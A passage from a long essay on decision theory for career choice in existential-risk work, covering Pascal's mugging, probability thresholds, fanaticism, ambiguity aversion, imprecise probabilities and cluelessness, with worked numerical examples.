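|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.9 | 1 in 10 million | 8.9 in 100 million |
| Biological | 0.1 | 5 in 10 million | 5.0 in 100 million |
| Asteroids | 0.01 | 5 in 10 million | 4.5 in 100 million |

AI is the better choice, because if she prevents a pandemic from ending the world, AI will probably end it anyway. Looking at each risk separately would lead her to choose biological risk or asteroids instead. To justify working on biological risk, she would have to reduce it by nine times as much as she could reduce the risk from AI, since 0.9/0.1 is 9. Even eliminating biological risk would raise the chance of survival by only about one percentage point, to 9.9%.

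The value of survival is the same whichever career she chooses, so she doesn't have to decide between Bostrom's estimate of the stakes and Thorstad's. If her uncertainties about the three probabilities are independent, she can use the same method with her average for each. But they may not be independent. For example, if a safe AI would also protect people from pandemics, work on AI is worth more than the table shows.

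The size of the correction depends heavily on how close the largest risk is to 100%. With Samotsvety's 25% for AI, she would need to be only 1.2 times as good at reducing biological risk, so she could nearly ignore the interaction. If the risk from AI were 99% instead of 90%, she would need to be 90 times as good, because that error of nine percentage points would cut the chance of surviving AI tenfold, from 10% to 1%.

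## The small chance that one person makes the difference

The person in the previous section who compared AI with biological risk could lower either risk by at most five parts in ten million. Many people feel that nobody should plan a life around such a small chance. They often call the argument for doing so a Pascal's mugging, a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff appears to require a choice that looks absurd.

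In 2007, Yudkowsky invented a case in which a stranger asks you for five dollars and promises to use powers from outside our universe to save a vast number of lives. He is almost certainly lying. But if you think there is a one in a quintillion chance that he is telling the truth, he can promise so many lives that the expected number saved is worth far more than five dollars.

You can refuse the stranger on grounds of expected value only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. One common prior halves the probability of a claim for every extra bit of information needed to describe it. Since 10¹⁰⁰ is about 2³³², a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives is then worth very little if the stranger's story takes many more than 332 bits to describe, which it may well do. But he can raise the promise to 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives by adding a few characters, and these don't make the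 story long enough to offset a number of that size.

You could assume instead that your chance of affecting N people is at most about 1 in N. Yudkowsky noticed that you could then never believe the stranger. Even if he tore open the sky in front of a crowd, you would still have to conclude that he was lying about the lives. Karnofsky's adjustment for rough estimates also makes the offer worthless, but it relies on the assumption that the error grows with the size of the promise.

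### A likely catastrophe and an unlikely rescuer

People who work on AI risk often answer that their case is different because the catastrophe is likely. Thornley responds with the story of the stranger who offers to fix God's coin. The 50% chance of hell doesn't affect the stranger's chance of fixing the coin, which Thornley puts at "1 in a bajillion".

The writer Ozy Brennan has defended the answer that Thornley rejects. Brennan thinks arguments from a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving the future are silly. But people who work in AI safety put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, 20% or 50%, and those are ordinary probabilities. If your library gives away ice cream one day a week and you can't remember which, you might still drop in. Brennan reluctantly gave a figure of about 1%, which is also the share of Americans in prison.

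The library example works because the 1-in-7 chance that today is the right day is also the chance that your visit gets you ice cream. For the newcomer in the first section, these two probabilities were very different, at 10% and 1 in 100,000. Brennan concludes, among other things, that governments should regulate a technology whose own developers think it might kill everyone. The argument is a good reason to do that, but it isn't enough to decide whether one person should change careers.

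A reader of Thornley's LessWrong post thought that most people who cite the high risk are talking about governments. In the reader's view, they are answering someone who doubts that society should take strong action, and they assume such action would help. Thornley accepted that assumption for the world as a whole or for the American government, but thought that, for an individual, the step from "the risk is high" to "you can avert it" was far too doubtful to leave unstated.

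Thornley nevertheless thinks the individual's chance is high enough, because the outcome is unsettled and a typical reader is at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will shape it. Readers can therefore influence these leaders indirectly, through people they know. Another reader agreed and reported that politicians and their staff are easy to meet and often already suspicious of AI companies.

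These are reasons to think she could get a hearing, but her chance of changing anything depends on how much influence remains after each step. To use invented figures, if each of four people passes on her concern effectively one time in ten, the chance that it reaches the decision-maker is 1 in 10,000. If each does so one time in a hundred, the chance is 1 in 100 million. The decision-maker then still has to act on it, and the action has to work. People with opposite aims are also only a few acquaintances away from the decision-maker.

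Thornley claims only that the chance is far higher than 1 in a bajillion, which may be enough to justify handing over a wallet. Somebody asked how much higher it must be to justify a career, since people take easy precautions against very unlikely events, such as wearing seat belts, without devoting their lives to them. The answer depends on what she would give up. If it is the vaccination job, worth 82 lives, she needs a chance of about 1 in 98 million, counting only people now alive.

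### Yudkowsky's rule

Yudkowsky has always rejected the mugger's reasoning, and he rejects it for existential risk too. "I don't multiply tiny probabilities by huge impacts," he wrote. In his experience, people who pursue a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff accomplish nothing. He also thinks they don't need to pursue such chances, because artificial intelligence, advanced biotechnology and several other technologies could each decide humanity's future. Someone working on a danger with a tiny chance of mattering should therefore be able to find another with a larger chance and equal stakes.

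If the stakes are equal, the larger chance also has the higher expected value, so Yudkowsky's rule and the expected-value calculation give the same answer unless the best available chance is tiny. He said he was usually comfortable leaving a one-time probability of 0.1% out of his plans. He thought 10% was much too large to leave out of a major strategic decision, though he would still be uneasy about building his life around it.

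One reader asked whether this ruled out giving $100 to MIRI, since so small a gift could hardly affect whether MIRI succeeded. Yudkowsky said it didn't, because in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar or worker changes the probability of success very little. He applies the rule to the whole effort, and objects only when the effort as a whole is unlikely to succeed and someone uses the size of the payoff to end the discussion.

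On this reading, the newcomer passes because her field has a 3% chance of averting a catastrophe, and her own 1 in 100,000 chance doesn't count against her. But a field can have a good chance of success without needing another member, so she still has to estimate how much she would add. She also has to decide what counts as one effort. She could treat all work on AI safety as one effort with a 3% chance, or her own research agenda as one effort with a 0.01% chance, and get different answers.

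Yudkowsky also worried about how people arrive at small probabilities. When the physicist Leo Szilard tried to interest Enrico Fermi in nuclear chain reactions, Fermi called them a remote possibility. Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

Yudkowsky thought Fermi's mistake was his 10% estimate, rather than a failure to multiply it by the stakes, since nothing in known physics made a chain reaction unlikely. He suspected that Fermi would have said 1% if he had foreseen Rabi's reply, or something like one in ten thousand if he had expected Rabi to object to 1% too. Several readers defended Fermi, because nobody had yet measured whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons. Whether or not Fermi's estimate was reasonable, a person who has agreed to ignore small chances has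 a motive to estimate a small one. She can usually do this by listing many things that must all go right and leaving out other ways she might succeed.

### One in a million

Many ordinary activities involve chances much smaller than the ones Yudkowsky leaves out. Gregory Lewis collected examples to show that a chance of one in a million is no reason to suspect a Pascal's mugging. In the aviation example from the first section, an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, yet planes are still designed to land on the remaining engine, and pilots still train in simulators for a failure just after take-off.

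Voting is a similar case. Lewis cites an estimate that the chance of casting the deciding vote among n voters is between 1/n and 10/n. With 100 million voters, that is 1 in 10 million at best. Some people vote because the better government would benefit everyone, and a strict rule against acting on chances below one in a million would forbid voting for that reason.

These examples show that people act on tiny chances, but a career differs from most of them because it takes decades, rather than the few minutes of a pilot's briefing, and because its effect can't be checked in the same way. Airlines run millions of flights a year, so a precaution that prevents one crash per million flights prevents several crashes a year, and investigators can check whether it works. The coming century will happen only once, so nobody can measure how often one researcher would have saved it.

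The newcomer from earlier has a 1 in 100,000 chance, which is above one in a million. The student in Hassan's calculation, also discussed earlier, is below it, with a chance of about 1 in 54 million once the calculation is rebuilt with marginal impact. Lewis says only that the worry about mugging is out of place above one in a million, not that smaller chances should count for nothing. He suggests that 1 in 10 billion might be small enough to raise the worry.

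He also admits that the size of a chance depends on how one divides up the action. From British accident figures, he estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. A person who did it every day for 60 years would have about a 16% chance of serious injury. Nobody thinks the habit is safe enough to ignore, but each crossing might seem so on its own.

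### Ignoring chances below a threshold

Some philosophers propose a formal rule against acting on tiny chances. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected utility can leave people needlessly poor and close to death, and that we should treat very small probabilities as zero however large the payoff. The philosopher Petra Kosonen lists several proposed thresholds in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview about her research. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk that sensible people ignore.

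| Threshold | Newcomer (1 in 100,000) | Hassan's student (1 in 54 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Ignore | Ignore |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Count | Ignore |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | Count | Count |

Monton thinks the threshold is partly a matter of personal choice. That is awkward here, because the newcomer's decision could depend on whether she prefers Buffon's figure or Condorcet's. The rule also doesn't help someone compare two careers if her chances of success in both are below her threshold. Hassan's student might have ten times as good a chance in one field as in another, but Buffon's rule would treat both chances as zero. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* lists this inability to compare small chances among the main objections.

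A worse problem is that the verdict depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Toby Ord has put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, far above any of these thresholds. But a century contains about 877,000 hours. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance of a catastrophe in any one hour is about 1 in 5 million. Someone who lists the hours separately and applies Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold will ignore every one of them, and so ignore the whole 1 in 6 risk. The same happens with Monton's threshold if she lists microseconds.

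Treating these as a single outcome requires a rule for which outcomes count as the same. Kosonen considers grouping outcomes by their value, but finds that this doesn't fully work, because every extra second before the end may add a little value and so create a new outcome. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously damages a person's ability to decide rationally, partly because the result always depends on how the possibilities are divided.

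For a career, the relevant version of the rule is to ignore improbable situations instead of improbable outcomes. There are three situations: the catastrophe happens whatever you do, it is avoided whatever you do, or your work determines whether it happens. If the third has a negligible chance, you disregard it under this rule. Kosonen (2023) asks in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* whether discounting small probabilities defeats the case for working on the far future, and considers this the strongest argument that it does.

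She replies that such a rule fails when many people share the work, just as a minimum chance of success failed in the field of 3,000. In her example, an asteroid is heading for Earth. To put numbers on it, suppose 100,000 people each control an interceptor with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting the asteroid. If all of them launch, the chance that at least one hits is over 99%, but under Buffon's threshold nobody would launch if launching had any downside. Kosonen thinks any version of the rule that avoids this result has to consider what people can achieve together, and people working together can make a real difference to existential risk. If no version avoids it, the rule is much less plausible.

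That is a convincing argument against a threshold for individuals, but it doesn't show that every individual should join. If the other 99,999 people launch, the last person makes the difference only if they all miss and she hits, a chance of about 1 in 3 million. Whether she should launch then depends on the cost. An ordinary expected-value calculation gives this answer without any threshold.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a better version of the rule but don't endorse it. This version ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a thin slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance and each slice is 0.01%. Removing the slices leaves extinction at 9.99% and survival at 89.99%. The newcomer lowers the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. That change falls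 within the range the rule keeps, so her contribution counts almost in full. The outcome in which the mugger rescues a vast number of lives is in the top slice, so the rule ignores it.

People who complain of muggings seem to want this distinction. But Kosonen points out that a person who follows the rule can end up paying for something she could have kept for free. The distinction also depends on her ranking outcomes for the whole world. If she instead ranks the possible sizes of her own contribution, she has a 99.999% chance of contributing nothing and the entire benefit is in the top slice, so under the same rule she should not bother.

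### Never ignoring them

Someone who sets no threshold has a different problem. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so the expected number of years rises almost tenfold. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

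Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for valuing uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive properties. Under a reckless theory, any sure thing, however good, is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. Hayden Wilkinson calls nearly the same property fanaticism. Under a timid theory, sometimes no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny reduction in its probability. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

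Maximising expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable outcomes can be. According to Beckstead and Thomas, reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff above any guaranteed finite one. A consistent fanatic might therefore have to leave AI safety for whatever career offered the best chance of an infinite reward, perhaps a religious one. Supporters of existential-risk work may not want to go that far. One defender of fanaticism, answering *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, accepts the wager when the payoff is moral and not just personal.

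Putting a limit on value avoids this, but produces timidity. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to change it so that, if switched on, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of malfunctioning and saving 999. That seems clearly better. She then repeatedly offers to multiply the larger number by ten and reduce the smaller one by one. After a thousand changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people with probability 9.9% and nobody otherwise. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original machine. It must then reject at least one of the changes, even though each means one fewer life saved in an unlikely case and ten times as many saved in a case 99 times as likely.

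Limits on value also have the odd consequence that, if events in distant galaxies long ago have already brought the world's value near its maximum, improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people would add almost nothing. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism are appealing but untenable in their full generality.

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Tarsney's earlier paper *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) shows that when a person is uncertain enough about the value of everything she can't affect, many gambles with high expected value become dominant in this sense, but gambles that depend on small enough probabilities don't.

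A rough illustration shows why. Suppose the number of people who survive for reasons beyond your control could be anything across a range of a million, with about a one-in-a-million chance of each total. Saving one person for certain raises the chance of reaching any given total by about one in a million. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people raises it by about ten in a million, so the gamble does better. But a one-in-a-billion chance can't raise it by more than one in a billion, however many people it might save. (For full dominance, the range also needs long, thin tails at both ends.)

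On this approach, the newcomer's choice depends on how uncertain she is about the rest of the world. If her uncertainty spans a million people, the vaccination job's 82 lives raise the chance of reaching a given total by 82 in a million, while her 1 in 100,000 chance of success in existential-risk work can't raise it by more than 10 in a million. If it spans ten billion, the vaccination job raises the chance by about 8 in a billion, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a billion people raises it by about 1,000 in a billion. Anyone who cares about the total value of the world is uncertain on at least the second scale, so Tarsney's middle way probably favours the newcomer's work, though it gives no support to acting on chances like the mugger's.

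### Being willing to fail

Many people object, more simply, that they would almost certainly achieve nothing. Joseph Carlsmith, whose six-step estimate of AI risk appeared earlier, answers this objection in *On expected utility, part 2*. He prefers a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people to saving one person for certain, and he thinks this can be the right choice even for someone who will make it only once.

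Part of his argument breaks the small chance into larger ones. Suppose you are indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many or none. Then you should also be indifferent between saving one person and tossing seven coins in a row to save 128 people if all seven land heads, which has a chance of about 0.8%. After six heads, you would accept the last toss as readily as the first. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people offers a higher chance of saving more people than the seven tosses do, so it must also be better than saving one.

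Carlsmith acknowledges that repeating the same steps without limit leads to fanaticism. Sixty-seven tosses would give a chance of about 1 in 10²⁰, close to the chance on the devil's last ticket. The argument supports accepting a 1% chance better than it supports accepting any chance, however small.

Carlsmith also asks what the people in danger would want. If 1,000 people are drowning, rescuing one of them at random gives each a 0.1% chance of living, and the gamble gives each a 1% chance. They would all prefer the gamble. A rescuer who turns it down makes everyone ten times less likely to survive, and Carlsmith suspects that this rescuer mainly wants to be someone who saved a life.

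That agreement is harder to get when choosing a career. If extinction would kill everyone, the newcomer's work to prevent it raises each living person's chance of survival by 1 in 100,000. Suppose the vaccination job would save its 82 lives among 100,000 children in one district (the population is invented). Vaccination would then raise each child's chance of survival by 82 in 100,000. Those children would want her to vaccinate, while nearly everyone else would want her to work on preventing extinction. Carlsmith doubts that knowing who would benefit should matter, but he doesn't argue the point. Someone who disagrees has a reason to prefer the vaccination job, and that reason doesn't depend on rough numbers.

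Wanting to be sure of having achieved something can also conflict with wanting things to go well. Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have criticised aversion to risk about one's own impact. In an invented example of the conflict, another team has a 50% chance of saving 100 people. You can take a job that saves ten more whatever happens, or a backup job that saves 21 if the team fails and none if it succeeds.

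| | Saved if the team succeeds | Saved if the team fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable job | 110 | 10 | 60 |
| Backup job | 100 | 21 | 60.5 |

The backup job saves slightly more people on average and makes the worst case much less bad, so someone who is cautious on behalf of the people in danger should take it. If she is cautious about her own record instead, she should take the reliable job, because she would be certain to save ten lives, while the backup job has an even chance of making no difference.

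Work against extinction is often like the backup job. It makes a difference only in a disaster that nobody else would have stopped, which is the case a cautious person should most want to improve. So Baez's aversion to risk could support the long shot if he applied it to the fate of the world instead of the results of his donation, assuming the work doesn't itself add to the danger. A person can still consider her own temperament, since someone who can't bear decades without visible results may work badly, which lowers her chance of making a difference.

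### A small chance and an unknown one

These objections are about how small the chance is, not how rough the estimate is. Anyone can calculate the exact chance that one ticket wins a fair lottery with 50 million tickets, but a person may still think it foolish to stake a career on odds like that, and better data wouldn't change her mind. Someone who complains that her chance of averting a catastrophe is a guess has a different objection, which more data might remove.

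One of Lewis's readers thought this difference explained which small probabilities are suspicious. If good astronomical records showed that a new tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, the reader would accept the number. But a number that is more or less made up could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and Karnofsky's kind of adjustment would then remove most of the expected value calculated from it. Lewis agreed that poor evidence matters, but preferred to allow for it with a sceptical prior or a numerical discount rather than treat such chances as a separate category.

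Carlsmith has less sympathy for people who say that they can't estimate a probability. In his example, deer may eat your garden if you go for a walk, and you value the garden as much as ten walks. You have no idea how likely the deer are to come, but you must go or stay even if you refuse to name a figure. If you want your choices to fit expected value, going means treating the chance as below 10%, and staying means treating it as above. Carlsmith accepts that expected value theory doesn't give you any evidence about the deer.

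Comparing two women with the same middle estimate shows how much the two complaints differ. The first knows that her chance of averting extinction is exactly 1 in 100 million. With eight billion people at stake, her job is worth 80 lives, so the vaccination job is very slightly better. The second knows only that her chance is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a trillion, and finds every factor of ten in that range equally plausible. Her average chance is about 1 in 184,000, so her job is worth about 43,000 lives.

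Nine tenths of that value comes from the possibility that her chance is better than 1 in 100,000. If she decides it can't be better than one in a million, the value falls to about 580 lives. She has good reason to be uneasy about a result that depends so much on the top of a range she can barely justify. But a rule of ignoring small chances wouldn't help her. Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 is inside her range, so she would have to estimate her chance first to know whether to ignore it.

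## Careers that might do harm: choosing when the estimate could be negative

The woman whose chance of averting extinction lay between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a trillion could assume that her work wouldn't make extinction more likely. Yudkowsky and Dickens, who doubted that work like Hassan's would help at all, might reject that assumption. If a career could do harm, its expected value is the expected benefit minus the expected harm, and subtraction magnifies relative errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected benefit is 25 lives and the expected harm is 20, and that each could be 20% higher or lower. The benefit is then between 20 and 30 lives and the harm between 16 and 24, so the expected value, estimated at 5 lives, could be anything from −4 to 14.

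Someone with an estimate like this may refuse to multiply the stakes by the chance of success because her evidence supports only a range of probabilities, and that range is too wide to show whether the work does more good than harm. As with Hassan's calculation, larger stakes wouldn't determine whether the result is positive or negative. She could take a weighted average across the range, but she may think she has no basis for choosing the weights.

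### Betting on unknown odds

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) reports that, for a $100 prize, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense if black is less likely than red. Yellow wins either bet in the second choice, so that choice makes sense only if black is more likely than red. No single probability of drawing black fits both choices. People who choose this way seem to want known odds, since the chance of red is exactly 1/3 and that of "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

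Most experiments on it use students, but Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested people who deal with unknown odds professionally. At the Paris climate conference in December 2015, they interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries, 43 of them negotiators. Each person bet on red or black and chose which of two urns to draw from. A correct bet paid €50, though only one participant in fifty would play for real money. One urn always held 50 red and 50 black balls. The other was one of these:

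- an urn in which a coin toss decides whether all the balls are red or all are black;
- an urn about which two experts with excellent records disagree, one claiming that every ball is red and the other that every ball is black;
- an urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion.

| Alternative to the 50–50 urn | Preferred the 50–50 urn | No preference | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
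| Coin toss | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| Disagreeing experts | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| Unknown proportion | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% |

Among 189 students who faced the same choices at Bocconi University, 70% preferred the 50–50 urn to the unknown proportion.

The experts' urn most resembles a career whose effects experienced people dispute. More policymakers avoided it than avoided the coin toss, although in both cases all the balls may be one colour and nothing favours red over black. Poor arithmetic explains only part of this result. Of the 58 policymakers who had a preference between the 50–50 urn and the urn with an unknown proportion, 24 were indifferent between the 50–50 urn and the coin toss, so they evidently understood that a coin toss gives even odds.

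But the experiment doesn't show how much people would give up to avoid unknown odds. A participant who picked a colour at random would win half the time whatever the urn contained, so they gave up nothing by preferring the 50–50 urn. Turning down a valuable career for the same reason could mean giving up a great deal. The preference also isn't wise just because it is common, and Berger and Bosetti describe whether it is rational as an open question.

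### Rules for a range of probabilities

Some philosophers think that when evidence is this poor, we should use an imprecise probability, represented by the set of all probability assignments the evidence allows.

Suppose a career has a 10 to 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 5 to 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and otherwise has no effect. Its expected value is 10 − 30, or −20, at worst and 40 − 5, or +35, at best. Whether someone should choose it over a safe job that is certain to do 1 unit of good depends on the decision rule they use.

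| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Use the midpoint of each range | The career, by 7.5 to 1 |
| Compare the lowest expected values | The job, by 1 to −20 |
| Exclude an option only if another is better under every probability | Either |
| Exclude an option if another is better under any probability | Neither |

The midpoints give an answer, but she needs a reason to favor the middle of a range. Midpoints can also be inconsistent. Suppose her evidence allows three views about the chances that a project will help, do nothing or do harm: 60%, 40% and 0%; 20%, 20% and 60%; or 10%, 80% and 10%. The midpoints of the ranges for each outcome are then 35%, 50% and 30%, which add up to 115%.

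Comparing the lowest expected values protects her from the worst estimate, but Mogensen objects that it requires extreme pessimism. If the top of the first range rose from 40% to 70%, the rule would still choose the job. The rule can also make people pay to avoid free information. Suppose she can either take $40 or bet on a fair coin that pays $100 if it lands heads. She takes the bet, which is worth $50. A friend who has seen the coin then offers to tell her whether exactly one of two claims is true, "the coin landed heads" or some unrelated claim. If she knows nothing about the unrelated claim, either answer leaves her with a probability range for heads of 0 to 100%. The bet's lowest expected value is then zero, so she takes the $40. Since she can foresee this, she would pay up to $10 not to hear the answer.

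Mogensen calls the rule that permits either option "maximality". He likes that it doesn't impose a preference that the evidence doesn't support. He thinks the rule is too plausible to dismiss, but he doesn't insist that it is correct.

Under maximality, she may choose either option, but that doesn't mean they are equally good. If the career and the job were equally good, any small advantage, such as a slightly shorter commute, would decide between them. But adding one unit to the career's value changes its range to −19 to +36, and she may still choose either.

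All these verdicts are based on the assumption that any probability of good can be paired with any probability of harm. That may be wrong, because influential work often has a higher chance of both helping and backfiring. Suppose the chance of harm rises steadily from 5% to 30% as the chance of good rises from 10% to 40%. The expected value then rises from 5 to 10, so the career beats the job across the whole range, and all four rules recommend it. Before concluding from the evidence that the expected value could be either positive or negative, she should check whether the most pessimistic estimates of benefit and harm could both be true.

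Someone who worries that a career might do harm should also check whether that worry is a reason to choose a particular alternative. Suppose she is considering research to make AI systems behave better, but fears it will speed up the development of dangerous AI. If she is right, campaigning to slow development could be very valuable.

| | If the research helps | If it speeds up dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
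| Research | +35 | −20 |
| Campaigning | −20 | +35 |
| Safe job | +1 | +1 |

Maximality still permits the safe job, because neither research nor campaigning beats it in both columns. But the job isn't the best option under any probability, because research and campaigning are each worth 7.5 if the columns are equally likely, and one of them is worth more than that otherwise. A stricter rule, which permits only options that are best under at least one probability, excludes the job.

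Mogensen discusses a similar case, in which a donor fears that saving children will cause harmful population growth. He says the donor should probably prefer family planning to some unrelated charity, but that a good alternative may not exist, since many sensible-looking programmes have achieved nothing or made things worse. The campaign in the table might do harm in both columns.

### Consequences that nobody can weigh

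The table treats the safe job as certain to do one unit of good, but ordinary jobs have unpredictable effects too. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) distinguishes two ways we might be unable to tell whether an action will do good.

Even helping an old lady across the road could do harm. The delay slightly changes when people get home, and therefore which children they conceive, and those children will affect the world for centuries. If there are 10,000 of these effects, each as large as the help itself and equally likely to be good or bad, their net effect will typically be dozens of times as large as the help, so whether the action turns out for the best is close to a coin toss. But for every way that helping her could lead to a dictator, there is an equally plausible way that not helping her could. The unforeseeable effects therefore add nothing to the expected value, and helping her is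 still the better choice.

Greaves thinks a different problem, which she calls complex cluelessness, is more serious. It arises when there are some reasons to think one option has better indirect effects, different reasons to think the other does, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Saving children might raise the population, or parents who expect their children to survive might have fewer. Either result could be good or bad. Foreign donations might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so she can't treat them like the stories about dictators. Greaves denies that we must give a claim a 50% chance whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

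The dispute about AI safety research has the same structure. Some argue that the research makes AI systems safer, and others that it makes them easier to sell. These arguments rest on different evidence, and neither is a reason to treat harm and benefit as equally likely.

Mogensen argues that a donor who cares only about doing the most good, holds imprecise probabilities and follows maximality need not prefer funding bednets to funding the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Granting one sick child's wish through Make-A-Wish costs about $7,500 on average, while GiveWell estimated in 2018 that bednets save a young child's life for about $4,500. But the bednets' effect on the long-term future is unknown, and even a tiny change in the risk of extinction could outweigh the lives they save.

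If Mogensen is right, the "safe" job could also do harm. Suppose its indirect effects could make its expected value anything from −30 to +32. Comparing the lowest expected values would now favour the existential-risk career, whose lowest is −20. Someone who rejects existential-risk work because its effects are unclear has to apply the same standard to the job she takes instead.

But Mogensen's argument depends heavily on the stakes. He cites a calculation by Bostrom in which lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. In Thorstad's model, with a constant risk of 20% per century and ten billion lives per century, the same reduction is worth about half a billionth of a life. Someone who accepts the smaller stakes can ignore such tiny changes in risk but still has to consider nearer-term effects, such as those on population and politics.

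Mogensen also admits that he can't prove a reasonable person's probabilities must be spread widely enough to support his conclusion, and relies on intuition instead. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual rankings are correct, but doesn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty. He is no more confident about projects to prevent extinction, because there is little evidence that they work and their long-term effects would take too long to observe.

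People face complex cluelessness in private life too. Greaves mentions choosing a degree, accepting a job and having children. Most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed, and she takes this as a sign that the discomfort people feel about altruistic decisions is either excessive or has some other cause. A commenter in *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise objects that arguments from cluelessness seem to apply to decisions about one's own interests. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, because people who pick the wrong degree usually discover the mistake within a few years but may never find out that they slightly raised the risk of extinction.

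In 2025, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni extended the problem to consequences that nobody has thought of, arguing that they may leave an impartial altruist with no justification for preferring any action to any other. The possibility of harm that Hassan overlooked is a small example. Better research might not be enough. Suppose she establishes that the career's known effects are worth exactly 7.5, but the effects she hasn't thought of could add anything from −10 to +10. The total is then between −2.5 and +17.5, so the career could still be worse than the safe job.

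She could reply that she has no reason to expect these effects to be bad rather than good, so they should count for zero, like the distant effects of helping the old lady. That reply is weaker in a field where most past surprises have been bad. If Dickens is right about past work on AI safety, the unknown effects of similar work are more likely to be bad than good.

### Turning down a sure gain

Vasco Grilo (2026), in a post on the same forum titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, dismisses the argument from unknown consequences because it relies on imprecise probabilities. The post takes its title and reasoning from a paper by the philosopher Adam Elga (2010), who argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities.

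His argument uses two bets on the same claim, offered one after the other. Bet A pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens. Suppose a person's probability for the claim ranges from 20% to 80%. The expected value of each bet is then between −$5 and +$10, so maximality permits her to decline A and then B, even though taking both would have earned her a certain $5.

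Somebody with an exact probability would never decline both A and B. If p is the probability of the claim, A is worth 15 − 25p dollars and B is worth 25p − 10, so she would decline A only if p were at least 60%, and B only if it were at most 40%.

Two temporary jobs that might each do harm can be certain to do good overall if one person holds both in turn. Suppose the first does 15 units of good if advanced AI arrives late and 10 units of harm if it arrives soon, while the second does 10 units of harm if it arrives late and 15 units of good if it arrives soon. Holding both does 5 units of good in either case. Someone who rejects both jobs because each might do harm gives up that guaranteed benefit.

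Defenders of imprecise probabilities have answered Elga in several ways. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich point out that a person who compares options by their lowest expected values and plans ahead will take both bets. If she takes A, she will also take B, because B removes the possible loss from A. If she declines A, she will decline B too and gain nothing, so she takes A. This reply defends comparing lowest expected values, a rule Mogensen considers too pessimistic, but it doesn't defend maximality.

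*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) replies that Elga assumes too much about rationality, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (Chandler) shows that at least one version of the imprecise view, though not every version, satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) argues that the problem disappears if we treat an imprecise probability as a case of vagueness.

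A person can also apply maximality to whole plans instead of single bets. Declining both bets is worth $0 and taking both is worth $5 under every probability, so the rule excludes declining both. But if she declines A anyway, B is then a bet whose expected value could be positive or negative, and only her commitment to the plan gives her a reason to take it. Someone choosing a career still has good reason to compare combinations of jobs, donations and later moves, because the risks of one may offset the risks of another.

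Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't determine which exact probability she should have. Any p from 0 to 100% avoids the loss. In the earlier example, one person could settle on a 35% chance of good and a 10% chance of harm, and another on 15% and 25%. Both people are consistent, but they disagree about whether the career is better than doing nothing. Greaves describes a sceptic who accepts this and thinks people should settle on their own probabilities and act on the result without discomfort. Greaves grants that the sceptic may be right.

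### Choosing what does well enough

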